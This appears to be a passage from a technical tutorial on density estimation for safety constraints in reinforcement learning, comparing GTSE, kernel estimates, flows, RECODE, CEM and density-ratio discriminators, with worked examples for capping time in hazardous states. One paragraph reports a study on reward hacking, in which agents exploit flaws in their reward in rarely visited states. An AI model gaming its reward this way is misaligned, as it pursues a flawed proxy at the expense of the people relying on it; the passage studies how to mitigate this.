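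The proposed method, GTSE, blends real future states with Gaussian noise. At blend level $k = 0$ the blend is all noise, whose density is known, and at $k = 1$ it is the real state. A network learns how fast the log density changes with $k$, and the program adds up these changes at 20 or 30 levels to get the log density of the real state. Training gives the observed next state a weight of $1-\gamma$ and the network's own prediction from the next state-action pair a weight of $\gamma$.

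The first test used a five-step task with two-dimensional states and actions. Partway through, each run commits at random to one of two directions, so the future density has separate peaks. The researchers trained on 20,000 runs, then used Spearman's rank correlation to compare the estimates with the true log density for 50 target states and 300 state-action pairs per target. This correlation is 1 when the estimates rank all cases correctly and about 0 when the ranking is random.

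The second test used a maze and 1,000 episodes of 501 steps. The models ranked 16 actions for each of 500 state-goal pairs. The researchers calculated the reference densities by dividing the maze into cells and counting the transitions between them. They also used each model to choose actions and recorded how often the agent reached its goal.

| Method | Five-step task | Maze, near goals | Maze, far goals | Goals reached |
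|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSE | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 38% |
| TMD (learns distances in time) | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0% |
| CRL (tells real futures from random states) | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.14 | 3% |
| TD-flows (continuous flow) | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0% |

Accuracy fell with distance to the goal, most sharply for CRL. Far goals usually have low densities, so the estimates may be less reliable for familiarity floors and caps on rare hazards, which depend on low densities. TD-flows, which learns to generate future states by moving noise along a velocity field, matched CRL and TMD on the five-step task but diverged in the maze. Venugopal and colleagues attribute the divergence to errors that arise when the flow learns from its own predictions.

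The test can't show whether any of these models could enforce a cap. A model whose densities were all ten times too high would still have a perfect rank correlation. The maze's reference values are counts over cells, so they don't reveal errors within a cell. GTSE estimates where the policy that collected the data would go, which may differ from where the current policy goes.

The value of $k$ at which the program stops would also affect a cap. In the two accuracy tests it stopped at 0.9999, which leaves almost no noise to blur the density. In the later robot experiments it stopped earlier, at 0.925 in some tasks, because the network is less reliable near $k = 1$. At 0.925, the remaining noise blurs the density roughly as much as a kernel with a bandwidth of 0.41 in the units of the state.

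The accuracy tests didn't include a KDE, a Gaussian mixture or a flow built from coupling layers. Ghugare and Eysenbach's coupling flow appears only in the control-performance comparison, where it reached an average of 9.7% of goals over seven tasks, compared with 37.9% for GTSE. It took 0.64 milliseconds per estimate, about twice as long as GTSE.

### A kernel estimate against a flow

An older experiment compared a KDE with a coupling flow. Pitis, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Entropy Gain Exploration for Long Horizon Multi-goal Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to explore a maze by repeatedly returning to rarely visited places. The agent drew 100 past positions from its buffer and chose the one with the lowest estimated density as its next goal.

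The program refitted the KDE at every training step, using 10,000 rescaled positions and a bandwidth of 0.1. The flow had six coupling layers and trained on 1,000 positions every second step. Agents made similar progress with either estimator, but very slow progress with random network distillation, the novelty score described earlier. Pitis and colleagues chose the KDE for their other experiments because it was fast and simple. They thought a flow might be necessary in higher dimensions, but their goals had at most six dimensions.

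This supports using a KDE to rank positions in two dimensions. It provides little evidence about caps, because the agent only had to find an unusually rare position among 100, and the researchers measured its progress through the maze rather than the accuracy of its density estimates.

### Doing without a density model

One way to avoid high dimensions is to count in a learned representation. Saade, Kapturowski and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking the Power of Representations in Long-term Novelty-based Exploration*, use a network to turn each observation into a shorter vector, called an embedding. Their method, RECODE, groups similar embeddings into clusters and stores a centre $m_l$ and a visit count $c_l$ for each. The soft visit count of a new embedding $e$ is

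$$N(e) = \sum_l (1+c_l)\,K(m_l,e),$$

where the kernel $K$ gives more weight to closer clusters and ignores distant ones. The kernel's width adapts to the typical distance between a new embedding and its nearest clusters.

At each step, RECODE multiplies all counts by a decay factor just below 1 and adds 1 to the cluster that receives the new state. Old visits therefore count for less over time, and new clusters eventually replace stale ones. Useful clusters can last for thousands of episodes while the estimate still responds to recent behaviour. Saade and colleagues argue that neural density models adapt too slowly and forget old data. With RECODE, an agent reached the end screen of the Atari game *Pitfall!* for the first time.

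The soft count isn't a probability density, because the kernel's width and the embedding both change during training, but it can still be used to estimate shares of recent visits. With a decay factor of 0.999, the counts add up to about 1,000 in the long run, so a cluster with a count of 20 holds about 2% of recent visits. Comparing this share with a cap requires identifying which clusters belong to the hazard, and the embedding may not preserve that information. It is trained to predict which action the agent took between observations, which filters out things the agent can't control. If a dangerous state differs from a safe one only in such a feature, both may end up in the same cluster.

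Nearest-neighbour methods keep the original state but estimate only its entropy. Yang and Spaan (2023), in *CEM*, use them to train agents that explore widely under a safety limit. The idea is that states have close neighbours where the density is high. If the $k$-th nearest of $N$ samples is at distance $r_k$, the local density is approximately

$$\hat p(s) = \frac{k}{N\,V_D\,r_k^D},$$

where $V_D$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in $D$ dimensions. Averaging the negative logarithm over the samples, with a small correction, gives the entropy.

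In tests on five tasks with up to 56 state variables, CEM was the only method that explored widely and kept safety costs below the limit. A similar method without a safety limit explored well but entered the hazards, while two safe baselines often explored too little.

The entropy can't show whether a particular state exceeds its cap, and using the local densities directly would be risky in high dimensions. With 56 variables, if every distance is 1% too short, every estimated density is about 75% too high. The same error shifts the entropy by a constant, so it doesn't change which policy explores most.

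CEM handles safety separately, by limiting the total cost of an episode. Its multiplier responds to the undiscounted total, so a violation near the end counts as much as one at the start. The policy still trains on discounted costs, which are less noisy. Using the undiscounted total addresses the late violations that were given little weight by the discounted limit in Wolf and colleagues' cart experiment, but CEM limits an average cost, not a density at each state. CEM also discards its samples after every update, so it offers no way to reuse a replay buffer.

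A third approach estimates a density ratio, here between the current policy and a reference policy. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, use this ratio to discourage agents from exploiting flaws in their reward in situations the reference policy rarely meets. They train a discriminator $g$ to tell the two policies' data apart by minimising

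$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\left[\log(1+e^{g(s,a)})\right] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log(1+e^{-g(s,a)})\right].$$

At the minimum, $e^{g(s,a)}$ equals the ratio $p(s,a)/p_{\text{ref}}(s,a)$.

Liu and colleagues prove that the average error of the ratio shrinks like $n^{-1/4}$ in the sample size $n$, up to a remaining model error. Halving the part that depends on $n$ therefore takes 16 times as much data. In practice, training the discriminator too little was also a problem. An earlier method updated it only a few times per round, and its agents still visited pairs that the reference policy never visited. More training reduced these visits. In two environments the discriminator flagged no unfamiliar pairs, and the researchers warn that it may have missed rare events.

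A program can use a ratio to enforce a relative limit, such as "at most twice as often as the reference policy". To check a numerical cap, it must also estimate the reference density and multiply the ratio by it. If the cap applies to a region, the program can instead count visits in the samples from the current policy, which it already needs to train the discriminator. The ratio also can't replace a familiarity floor. If both policies visit a pair once in 100,000 steps, the ratio is 1, although the pair is almost absent from the data.

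### Choosing an estimator for two variables

Suppose a motor's state consists of its speed and temperature, both rescaled to between 0 and 1, and the policy may spend at most 2% of its discounted time above a temperature of 0.9. This limit applies to a whole region of states, so the program should freeze the policy, run it for a number of episodes and count the time steps spent above 0.9, weighting each by its discount.

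The safety margin can come from a bootstrap, which measures how much the result varies when the program resamples its data:

1. Calculate the share of hot states in each episode, with later steps discounted.
2. Draw as many episodes as there are in the data, with replacement, and average their shares.
3. Repeat step 2 1,000 times and take the 95th percentile of the averages.
4. Compare this upper limit with the cap, and use it in place of the raw estimate when updating the multiplier.

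If 200 episodes have an average hot share of 1.5% and a standard deviation of 4%, the upper limit is about 1.97%, just below the cap. With only 50 episodes, it would be about 2.4%, and the policy would fail the check. Resampling whole episodes is essential because treating individual states as independent makes the upper limit far too low. If each of the 200 episodes has 100 steps, treating all 20,000 states as independent would give a limit of 1.64%.

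A bootstrap fails if no episode contains a hot state, because every resample then gives zero. The program can instead use an upper confidence limit on the chance that an episode contains a hot state. After 200 episodes with no hot state, the 95% limit is about 1.5%. The average hot share can't exceed that chance, so the policy passes.

If the cap instead applies to the density at every combination of speed and temperature, a KDE on recent states is a reasonable choice. In two dimensions, a Gaussian KDE with bandwidth $h$ can't exceed $1/(2\pi h^2)$. At $h = 0.1$ this maximum is 15.9, so the KDE could never detect a violation of a cap of 20. Reducing $h$ to 0.05 raises the maximum to 63.7.

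A bootstrap would measure the noise in the kernel density estimate (KDE) but not the flattening of its peaks, so the margin should come from held-out episodes. Suppose the KDE has a peak of 12 and puts 3% of visits in a small box around that peak. If the upper confidence limit on the share of held-out visits in the box is 4%, scaling the peak by 4/3 gives 16, which is still below the cap. The box must be narrower than the peak, or the comparison won't detect the flattening inside the box.

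### Choosing an estimator for thirty variables

Suppose a robot has 30 joint angles and speeds, and its gripper may be within 10 centimetres of a shelf at most 1% of the time. This cap depends only on the distance to the shelf, so the program can calculate that distance at each step and count the steps within 10 centimetres, with the same bootstrap margin as for the motor. With ten such caps, a 99.5% confidence limit for each keeps the chance of wrongly passing any of them at or below 5%.

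A cap on the joint density of all 30 variables would be a poor design because that density is hard to estimate and depends heavily on units. Shrinking the scale of every variable by 10% would multiply it by about 24. The limit would be better restated in terms of the few quantities that make a state dangerous. Irrelevant variables may also hurt performance. In a maze task with a four-legged robot, GTSE's success rate rose from 53% to 68% when Venugopal and colleagues hid everything except the horizontal position from it.

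A familiarity floor may need to cover all 30 variables and the robot's actions, since an unusual combination of them can make the predictive model unreliable. A flow trained on the same data as the predictive model is a sensible starting point here. The threshold can again be a percentile of the log densities of held-out episodes.

To allow for training error, the program can train several flows on bootstrap samples of the episodes. Suppose the threshold is a log density of -40, and the flows give a proposed state-action pair an average log density of -36 with a standard deviation of 3. Subtracting two standard deviations gives -42, so the program should reject the pair even though the average is above the threshold.

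This margin doesn't cover mistakes that all the flows share, such as bridges between regions. A stronger test is to retrain the flows without an entire behaviour, such as backward walking. If 120 of 1,000 backward-walking pairs still pass, the floor accepts 12% of an unfamiliar behaviour. The designer can raise the floor until only 1% pass, then check how many familiar pairs from other held-out episodes it now rejects. If the robot can no longer do its job, a different measure may work better, such as the ensemble disagreement in Seo and colleagues' driving task.
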